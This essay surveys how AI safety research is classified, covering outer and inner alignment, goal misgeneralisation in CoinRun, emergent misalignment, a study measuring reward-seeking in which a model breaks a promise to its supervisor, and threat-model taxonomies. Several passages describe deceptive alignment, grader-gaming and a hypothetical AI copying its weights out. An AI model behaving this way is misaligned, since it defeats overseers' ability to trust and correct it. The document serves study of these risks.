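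A negative correlation with capabilities can also mislead. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it. But a developer could improve the score by making a model worse at everything, so a study of unlearning also has to show that the model kept its other skills.

Fixing insecure code, one of the systemic safety directions that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021, now appears to improve with general capability. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), language models repaired 77% of vulnerabilities overall, the strongest model repaired 90%, and larger models were more reliable than smaller ones. Ren and colleagues would take this as a reason for safety researchers to work on something else. That inference is weaker here, because attackers also gain from better models, and a repair rate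 does not measure whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### Debate, cyberattack tests and logical induction

*Prover-Estimator Debate*, the protocol in which one system defends a claim and another assigns probabilities to its parts, belongs under alignment if classified by the problem it addresses. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an "adversarial truth-finding process" as a possible remedy for systems that game a stand-in for the real goal by deceiving people to win their approval, but they present it as an advance in monitoring. The protocol counts as alignment when developers use it to train a model to be honest, and as monitoring when they use it to check a finished model's claims. The capability rule is hard to apply because the paper's main results are proofs and there are no benchmark scores to correlate. If debate helped to train models that answer harder questions correctly,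 it would probably also raise general capability.

The Google DeepMind study of cyberattacks by Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa fits much better here than in the scheme of specification, robustness and assurance, where there was no malfunction to classify. Under monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues call for a continually updated set of tests for hazardous capabilities, and the study's 50 challenges are a set of this kind. Systemic safety is a plausible second label, because the results can help defenders decide where to concentrate, but monitoring fits better because the study measures a danger and does not build a defence. The distinction matters to Hendrycks, who in a later post limits cyberdefence research to clearly defensive tools, such as detectors, and excludes programs that automatically probe systems for weaknesses.

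*Logical Induction* presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to questions that would take too much computation to settle. This topic would fit under monitoring, and the later post includes the goal of building models with calibrated confidence on such questions. But the post covers only problems suited to machine-learning experiments, and the 2021 paper defines its field as machine-learning research. *Logical Induction* has no trained model or benchmark, so its method places it outside the scheme.

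### Alignment as one category of four

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the wider scope of the 2021 scheme with the 2016 list of accident problems, which concentrated on alignment and robustness. Specification, robustness and assurance all concern the AI system itself, but the 2021 scheme also includes work that doesn't change any advanced AI model. For example, a better intrusion detector qualifies because it could stop someone from stealing a dangerous model or taking control of a safe one.

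Including systemic safety is a real gain, because a perfectly aligned model offers little protection if a criminal can alter it, and a scheme built around one system makes that easy to overlook. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the four categories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. The comparison supports work on all four, but not equal amounts of it. Someone who expects the main danger to come from systems with goals of their own could accept every category and still want most of the money to go to alignment. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) keeps the four approaches but treats alignment as a separate hard problem and groups the other three together. Hendrycks recalled that even the experts who commented on the 2021 draft disagreed about certain alignment problems, which some thought unimportant and others thought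 the most critical.

Systemic safety also has no obvious outer limit. The 2021 paper ties it to hazards that could make machine-learning systems fail or fall into the wrong hands. *Systemic Safety*, a section of an online textbook, widens it to real-world risks that AI progress may worsen, including engineered pandemics. A pandemic need not affect any AI system, so by this definition a program that scans hospital samples for new pathogens could count as AI safety research, as could much work on disinformation. Counts of papers or funding will be higher under the broad definition, partly because they include work that the researchers doing it regard as medicine or computer security.

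The capability rule only partly limits this growth. It can exclude a project that mainly produces a better general-purpose model, but it easily admits a narrow pathogen detector. The rule also makes a project's status as safety research depend on measurements that change. In a later post, Hendrycks tentatively includes forecasting tools for political leaders, but would discourage the work if it began to advance general capabilities. The same forecasting project could therefore count as safety research one year and not the next, even if its purpose and methods stayed the same.

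## Outer and inner alignment

Many researchers divide the alignment problem by where in training a goal goes wrong. A developer may choose the wrong training objective, or a system may learn a different goal even when the objective is right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named these the problems of outer and inner alignment. Later writers used both terms more loosely, which led to much of the argument about them.

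### The two gaps

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it doesn't qualify. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and its criterion for choosing between settings the base objective. In reinforcement learning, this objective is usually the expected reward.

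A trained network may not be an optimiser, but it might have learned to predict the results of several courses of action and pick the best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that plans this way a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) and its standard the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good results in training, and no programmer writes it.

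In plainer words, the terms form a chain:

intended goal → training objective → learned goal

Outer alignment is the task of making the training objective match the intended goal. Inner alignment is the task of making the learned goal match the training objective. Once training ends, only the learned goal, of the three, affects what the system does.

A maze in which every door is red shows how the inner gap can stay hidden. Compare two objectives:

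O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

Suppose a developer trains an agent to reach the doors in a maze where all the doors are red. Reaching doors (O_base) and reaching red objects (O_alt) always give the same score in this maze, so the agent may learn either objective. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned O_alt will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end.

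In this original sense, a model can have an inner alignment problem only if it is an optimiser, which depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from behaviour alone. Developers might avoid the problem by preventing learned optimisers from arising. The later sense is much broader. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes inner alignment as the question of whether a system robustly fulfils the objective it was given, and presents the 2019 definition as a "relatively formal" version. In this broader sense, the term can cover any failure to generalise, and preventing learned optimisers no longer avoids the problem because every model generalises somehow.

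### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of an inner failure comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For testing, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

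In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One proposed test distinguishes this from an agent simply getting stuck by comparing two probabilities for the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and the second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is following a rule with no goal. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation when reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small gridworld, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that went to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

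A raw score can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt at a solution, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may only reflect skill at staying alive.

It is also unclear what the agent had learned to pursue. Langosco and colleagues gave some levels an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept running all 114 times it reached the wall. The system had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall. The actor had apparently learned "go right" and the critic "get to the wall", so even this small agent had no single learned goal to put at the end of the chain. Langosco and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not show that the agent was an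 optimiser. CoinRun is therefore an inner alignment failure only in the broad sense.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level. The agent in *CoinRun* reached 71.70% without any new rewards after exploring 50 of the altered levels.

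### Which objective?

Whether the CoinRun failure is inner or outer depends on what counts as the training objective. If the objective is the reward function on all inputs, which gives 10 points for touching the coin wherever it is, the failure is inner, because an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward and so its goal differs from the objective. If the objective is only the reward the agent actually received in training, the failure is outer. Those rewards fit "go right" and "get the coin" equally well, so the learned goal matches the objective, but the objective does not specify what the designers wanted. Moving 2% of the coins in training does not settle which classification is right, because it changes the rewards received without changing the reward function.

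Most people would choose the reward function, since it is a short program that gives a definite answer for every level. When a human approves or rejects a model's work, no such program defines the objective. *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (Shah, 2023) describes an imagined AI that writes changes to software and earns a reward whenever a human programmer accepts one. The programmers always judge correctly during training, but after deployment the AI builds farms where captive humans spend all day accepting useless changes. The failure is inner if the objective was "how well the change works, as judged by a programmer" and outer if it was "the probability that a programmer accepts the change", and nothing that happened in training determines which of these was the objective.

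Shah put this story to at least ten full-time alignment researchers, and most called it an outer failure. He then added to the story that the AI had been planning its takeover all along and had written useful changes to win trust. Almost everyone called this version an inner failure. Yet it is the same story with more detail, so anyone who is sure that the longer version is inner should have called the shorter one inner or ambiguous. One reader also objected that a reward the model never received had no influence on it, so it is odd to sort the failure by that reward, even if we know what it would have been.

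What counts as a correct objective is also ambiguous. Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, suggests that the terms "inner" and "outer" were made for a general AI, whose objective would have to capture all human values. For a system that only answers questions, a reward for correct answers feels like a correct objective, although it leaves out nearly everything else people care about.

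### Ngo's three framings

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, had already tried to define the distinction precisely, with three definitions and an intermediate version between the first two. Ngo finds the distinction useful and is refining it, but each refinement also exposes a weakness in the definition before it.

Framing 1 classifies failures by how a policy behaves in a new environment. When the policy acts competently but undesirably, the failure is outer if the original reward function would score the behaviour highly and inner if it would score it poorly. This requires applying the reward function to situations it was not made for. The correct score becomes less clear in stranger situations, which are also the ones that matter most.

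Under Framing 1.5, failures are therefore classified by their main cause. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards mainly caused it, and inner if the main cause was inductive bias, the tendency of a learning system to generalise in one way rather than another. Ngo suggests measuring how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. But both factors contribute to everything a policy does, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

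Framing 2 defines misalignment in terms of the model's internals, as Hubinger and colleagues did. A model's goals are internal representations of outcomes that closely track its estimates of how good those outcomes are, and the model is misaligned if its final goals fit human preferences badly. The test of changed rewards then classifies the bad goals as outer or inner misalignment. A model with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Applying this framing requires interpretability tools that can find a model's goals, which is much more than Framing 1 requires.

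Framing 3 covers systems that keep learning after release. If better feedback during use could have corrected a system's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe, the failure is a new, "online" kind of outer alignment failure. If the goals resist correction, researchers look for the cause in the original training. Whether "in time" means ten training steps or 100,000 depends on how fast the system could do serious damage.

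Ngo encourages researchers to switch between the framings, which is good advice for thinking about a problem but makes papers harder to classify. He also puts reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that delivers its rewards, in a third category.

### Shah's objection to sorting

Shah advises against sorting arbitrary failures as outer or inner alignment failures. He thinks most cases are mixtures, though he accepts that some are clear, such as CoinRun and CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent collects points by going in circles. Researchers at DeepMind had already used the general forms of these two failures, goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming, to sort accounts of existential catastrophe.

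Under the definition that comes closest to working, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the model generalised badly from it. This avoids guessing about rewards in situations that never came up, and it suggests a remedy for each type: repairing the feedback for outer failures, and widening the range of training situations for inner ones. But the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and only those, both versions of the software story are inner failures. If it means rewarding good outputs chosen for good reasons, the version with the secret plan becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that the AI did to deceive them.

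One reader defended the distinction for training that judges only external behaviour. In that case both stories are inner failures, because the AI was never rewarded during training for acting against the programmers' intentions. Shah agreed that this definition is workable, but asked how many pieces of bad feedback would turn an inner failure into an outer one. He would keep the two ideas only as parts of a plan in which developers first create good feedback and then look for new situations where the system would still act badly.

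His objection is decisive against a scheme that must assign each failure to only one category. It is weaker against checking each failure for both outer and inner alignment problems, since a failure can have both and they have different remedies.

### Turner's objection to the plan

Alex Turner also argues against the plan in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). As he understands it, the plan is to write an objective that captures what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective.

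Turner thinks writing a safe objective is harder than the whole alignment problem. Suppose an AI chooses plans only by how many diamonds an evaluator expects them to produce. It will choose a plan that fools the evaluator into giving a higher score over one that makes more diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluator can be fooled. Nobody has written a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry.

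The plan also assumes that the training objective should embody the goal the AI ends up with. Turner replies that rewards change a network's weights as a chisel changes a block of stone, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws.

Turner disputes the last step by pointing to people. The brain has its own reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising that circuitry's output. In terms of outer and inner alignment, human values are inner alignment failures, and a developer who insists on preventing such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner guesses that the comparison is worth only about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds in his favour.

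Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, has conceded part of this. In a passage Turner quotes, he says "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to presume that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and a model that optimises for it. He also gave Turner a milder reading. Suppose a trainer watches an AI through a window and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. A clever AI could fool the trainer by replacing the window with a screen. On the milder reading, that possibility does not matter if training produces an AI that cares about gold coins. Turner found this largely compatible with his own view, though Hubinger still expected that trainers would have to worry about the screen in practice.

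Another reader accepted that rewards only shape a network, but thought this makes alignment harder because developers have even less control over what the network becomes. Turner's essay gives no strong reason to reject this. The essay makes a good case against demanding a perfect objective, but when a model turns out badly, developers still need to find out whether the rewards were wrong or the model learned the wrong thing from good ones.

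### Emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training produced broadly malicious models. This failure has both outer and inner faults. The bad feedback clearly mattered, because models fine-tuned on wrong advice became misaligned, while models fine-tuned on correct advice in the same subjects did not. Ngo's test of causes therefore classifies the failure as outer.

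But the bad feedback does not explain why the misalignment spread. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A score carries far less information than an example of a bad answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues infer that models learn general misalignment easily, perhaps because they already represent it. In four open-weight models, Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened those related to being an assistant. This looks like an inductive bias left by pretraining, which would be an inner fault in the broad sense. Neither paper shows a model searching through plans with a stored objective, so the original definition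 does not apply.

### Seeking reward

A model may also learn to pursue the grade itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy got the reverse. The measure is

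grader gap = (rate of double quotes when only the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when only the leadership prefers them)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing one. The opposition matters because a model that learned only that the grader prefers double quotes might attribute that preference to everyone.

They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the other party was the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less when those other parties conflicted with each other. The trend toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and mixed on two of the other evaluations.

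In one evaluation of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9% when the model believed that honesty would be graded.

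To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

Whether reward-seeking is an outer or an inner failure depends on the definition:

| Definition | Running past the coin | Seeking reward |
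|---|---|---|
| A learned optimiser departs from the training objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No evidence of an optimiser | Outer if reward is the final goal, inner if it is a means |
| The original reward function would score the behaviour poorly (Ngo's Framing 1) | Inner | Depends on the case |
| The learned goal does not fit the rewards given in training | Outer | Outer |
| Inductive bias was the main cause (Ngo's Framing 1.5) | Inner | Inner if better rewards would not have helped |
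| Training rewarded only good outputs (Shah) | Inner | Inner, unless graders also rewarded cheating |
| Training rewarded only good outputs chosen for good reasons (Shah) | Outer | Outer |

Under the original definition, if the training objective is the grader's score and a model values that score for its own sake, inner alignment has succeeded, because the learned goal matches the objective exactly. The failure is entirely one of outer alignment, since the score differs from what the developers wanted. A model that seeks approval to avoid modification, and so protect some other goal, is deceptively aligned, which is an inner alignment failure. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish these cases, because both models act on their beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that caring about reward on the current task is one of several similar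 motives, which carry different risks.

Under Framing 1, whether the failure is outer or inner depends on the case. Breaking a promise to pass a coding test would probably have scored well with a grader that checks only the test, so that failure is outer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a user asking a model for an odd number. The model answered 4 after noticing stray text about a "grader" that rewards even numbers. Any sensible reward for following instructions would mark that answer wrong, so this failure is inner.

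The comparison with CoinRun also shows a limit of the usual remedy for inner failures, which is to train on a wider range of tasks. Moving the coin worked because it created levels where "go right" earned no reward. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each grader wants scores highly in every new environment, so more varied tasks may never penalise it. Punishing it for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders check. By the standard of Ngo's Framing 3, such a goal would resist correction. Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base rewards partly on a model's internal activity, which would turn some inner failures into outer ones that developers could see and fix.

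### Research outside the pair

The distinction between outer and inner alignment classifies faults in how a system gets its goals, so it suits only part of the field. *Prover-Estimator Debate* fits well under outer alignment, since its protocol is meant to give accurate feedback on claims that people cannot check themselves. Misuse mostly falls outside the distinction, as it does with the scheme of specification, robustness and assurance, because a model that helps a criminal may have the goal its developer intended. Google DeepMind's tests of cyberattack skills and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also fall outside, since both concern what a model can do, whatever its goals are.

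The division into outer and inner alignment also has no separate category for checking what a model has learned. The method in *Circuit Tracing* might help someone discover a learned goal, but it would be just as useful if that goal turned out to be the right one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), in its sketch of the safety field, uses outer and inner alignment to explain only the word "alignment", and lists control (constraining harmful behaviour) and interpretability as separate kinds of work.

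The chain also covers only one system and one intended goal. Each of the two price-fixing trading agents can be both outer and inner aligned while their customers still pay too much.

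## Sorting by threat model

Sorting by threat model means grouping research by the danger it could reduce. A threat model describes what would cause a particular harm and how that cause would lead to it. The division into outer and inner alignment, by contrast, describes how a system comes to have a bad goal but not what harm follows.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the path to harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same skills can help medical research, so the hazard does no harm until someone misuses it. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" because "threat modeling" suggests an attacker, and some dangers don't involve one. Alignment researchers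 use "threat model" for dangers with or without an attacker.

A threat model also depends on what sort of AI people will build. In the talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah splits a threat model into a development model (how we get powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI leads to catastrophe). Without a development model, a proposed solution may not apply to any real system. A risk model helps researchers find solutions in the first place. Shah says both should assume the same kind of AI. At the time of the talk, he thought nobody had yet produced compelling examples.

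### DeepMind's grid of 2022

*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team, presents an early scheme of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. It reviews published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe and sorts them by technical cause and path to catastrophe. The technical cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, or both. The path runs through either a misaligned system that seeks power or the interaction of many systems. A companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, puts Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI under both causes and the power-seeking path.

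The team wanted the grid to help them generate and choose research projects, and they judged each account by how useful it was for that. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a later document from an internship at EffiSciences, objects that the technical causes are too coarse to represent what some of the original writers had in mind. The grid also covers only misaligned AI, so it leaves out misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from an obedient chatbot.

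### Four areas of risk

Google DeepMind's later scheme is much wider. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. They distinguish four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
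- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it gives answers that stand up to human checking but that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm through a short series of outputs without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
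- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues sort threats by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against hostile people differ from defences against hostile AI. A cyberattack can therefore count as misuse or misalignment, depending on whether a person or the AI system intends it.

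"Knowingly" has a broad meaning here. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the system or its training and the designers would not endorse that reason. A lending model that marks down minority applicants is therefore misaligned, even though it has no plan to hurt anyone. A joke about death that upsets a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. This broad meaning makes the study of emergent misalignment by Wang and colleagues much easier to place than it was under outer and inner alignment. Shah and colleagues treat specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as two sources of misalignment, so the study belongs in that category whether the bad training data or the model's way of generalising is more to blame.

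Most of the plan concerns misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They allow for exceptions in military use and in research that accidentally produces a dangerous technology.

The plan sets structural risks aside for a different reason. It describes them as a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply. The omission therefore reflects what one company can do and is little evidence of how large the danger is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* falls largely into this area. The two price-fixing trading agents finally have a category, but the plan offers no dedicated research on it.

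Shah and colleagues also warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which is both misalignment and misuse. They would combine the defences from both areas. That works for planning defences, but anyone counting papers by area still has to decide where to put papers on mixed cases.

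### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts AI risks into three classes. Malicious use covers crime using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are reliability failures and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

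The malfunctions category includes two risks that Google DeepMind treats separately, mistakes and misalignment. An agent that unknowingly burns out a power line and one that escapes its operators' control are both malfunctioning, but they need different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect systems to make fewer mistakes as they become more capable, while misaligned systems become harder to supervise. A funder supporting "work on malfunctions" could therefore end up funding research that reduces one risk and increases the other.

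The word "systemic" also causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. They note that the EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Under the EU's code of practice, as Chin describes it, chemical and biological weapons are therefore a systemic risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues put them under malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues use "systemic safety" in a third sense, for a group of defences.

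The 2026 edition covers fewer risks than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel. The omission of privacy therefore doesn't by itself mean that experts stopped worrying about it.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Many other organisations have published lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects them in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version classifies 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks in two ways.

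The Causal Taxonomy records how a risk arises. It has three variables, and each risk gets exactly one value on each:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI, or other
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, or other
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or other

"Other" includes cases where the original source was unclear. A fraudster's use of a chatbot to write scam messages would count as human, intentional and after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains by the kind of hazard or harm, and a risk may belong to more than one.

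| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
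| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental damage |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

The two taxonomies make gaps in the published lists easy to see. On average a framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of frameworks and AI welfare in 3%. About 62% of the classified risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues think this imbalance could hide dangers from the development of AI.

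The repository's totals count mentions of risks, so a danger that ten frameworks mention can appear ten times. In December 2025, the project's *Repository Update* (2025) gave a total of just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The total later rose because the project added nine documents, so the increase is no sign that AI had become more dangerous. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks as they did.

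Applying the categories requires judgement. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches published sources for evidence that one of the 24 risks applies to a particular use of AI. The paper argues that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because the answer depends partly on which harms they choose to consider. Three experts checked a sample of 50 of the program's results, and pairs of them agreed 72% of the time on average.

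One of the program's errors was to rule out poor capability as a risk for a tool that forecasts house prices, because it had found research on highly accurate forecasting models. The example was based on a real case in which the property company Zillow closed a division because its price predictions were inaccurate. This kind of search helps even less with dangers that nobody has documented yet.

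### Matching research to dangers

None of these schemes shows how much research addresses each danger. To find out, someone has to decide which dangers each piece of research would reduce. Hendrycks and Mazeika created a form, the X-Risk Sheet, that researchers can use to do this for their own papers. Arb Research has tried to sort the whole field this way.

Arb Research's 2025 survey uses a list of 13 problems that David Dalrymple (known as davidad) published in 2023. The reviewers tagged each agenda with the problems it would help solve. The counts below come from *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website. A "pivotal process" is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

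| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might copy itself out | 8 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) is unnatural for an agent with a goal | 6 |
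| Pivotal processes should be fair and sane | 4 |
| Humans cannot be full parties to an agreement on values with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Pivotal processes probably require incomprehensibly complex plans | 0 |

The three most common problems account for 79 of the 128 tags. Four times as many agendas address the difficulty of specifying values as address corrigibility, even though a system that accepts correction would give people a chance to repair a badly specified goal. A list of techniques could not reveal this kind of imbalance. Its categories come from existing work, so none can be empty, whereas a list of dangers can include one that nobody is working on.

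*Methodology*, a companion page on the same website, calls the tags the reviewers' "best guess" about what an agenda would affect if it succeeded. Agendas therefore count equally, regardless of their size or how likely they are to work. Arb Research says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry.

The zero in the last row of the table is particularly doubtful. That row covers the threat that a plan might be too complex for humans to check. Scalable oversight addresses the same difficulty, so some of the 26 agendas concerned with fooling supervisors would probably help with complex plans too.

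A tag also shows only which threats an agenda helps with, but work on one threat can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They think alignment methods that don't increase this risk are possible in principle, and they recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance to counter the misuse of aligned systems. An accurate table would need to show which threats some agendas make worse, but nobody could fill in those entries with much confidence.

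### Research that serves one danger or several

Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa's Google DeepMind study of cyberattacks is easy to place by threat model. Its team started from real attempts to use AI in attacks, so the danger is misuse, specifically cyberattacks. The study was about AI helping human attackers, though the same tests would arguably also show whether a misaligned system could carry out attacks of its own. Even with a clear threat model, the study could plausibly go in either of two subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, one for cyberattacks and weapons and one for dangerous capabilities.

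*Circuit Tracing* does not fit under any single threat. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the method to cases where a model's written reasoning does not match its internal computation. Other interpretability researchers hope to detect hidden goals or emergent misalignment, both mentioned in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). Shah and colleagues call interpretability an "enabler" because it could strengthen several defences without being a defence itself. In 2025 they thought it was still too immature for uses such as catching a misaligned system that passes its tests.

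An interpretability paper that helps with four dangers can be counted in three ways, all of them misleading. Counting it once under each danger makes one paper look like four. Counting a quarter of it under each keeps the total right but makes the paper look like a minor contribution to all four, although a better understanding of how a model works may be just as useful against each danger as if it addressed only that one. Counting it under a single danger hides its relevance to the other three. The MIT taxonomy avoids the choice by treating lack of transparency as a risk in its own right, which gives interpretability a category but relabels the absence of a technique as a danger.

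*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* would count as protection against criminals in one scheme and against the AI itself in another, because the schemes list different threats. Shah and colleagues discuss removing dangerous skills as a defence against misuse. Arb Research left misuse out of its survey's scope, and davidad's list has no entry for it. The survey includes the paper under unlearning, an agenda that it tags with three other problems: hacking software supervisors, escaping from confinement, and humanlike minds that are not safe.

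### Disputed forecasts

Several of the 13 problems concern superintelligence. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, has little reason to care how many agendas address them. Davidad's list comes from one view of the field, as the survey's website acknowledges, and people who don't share that view may think it sensible that few agendas address a problem others see as neglected.

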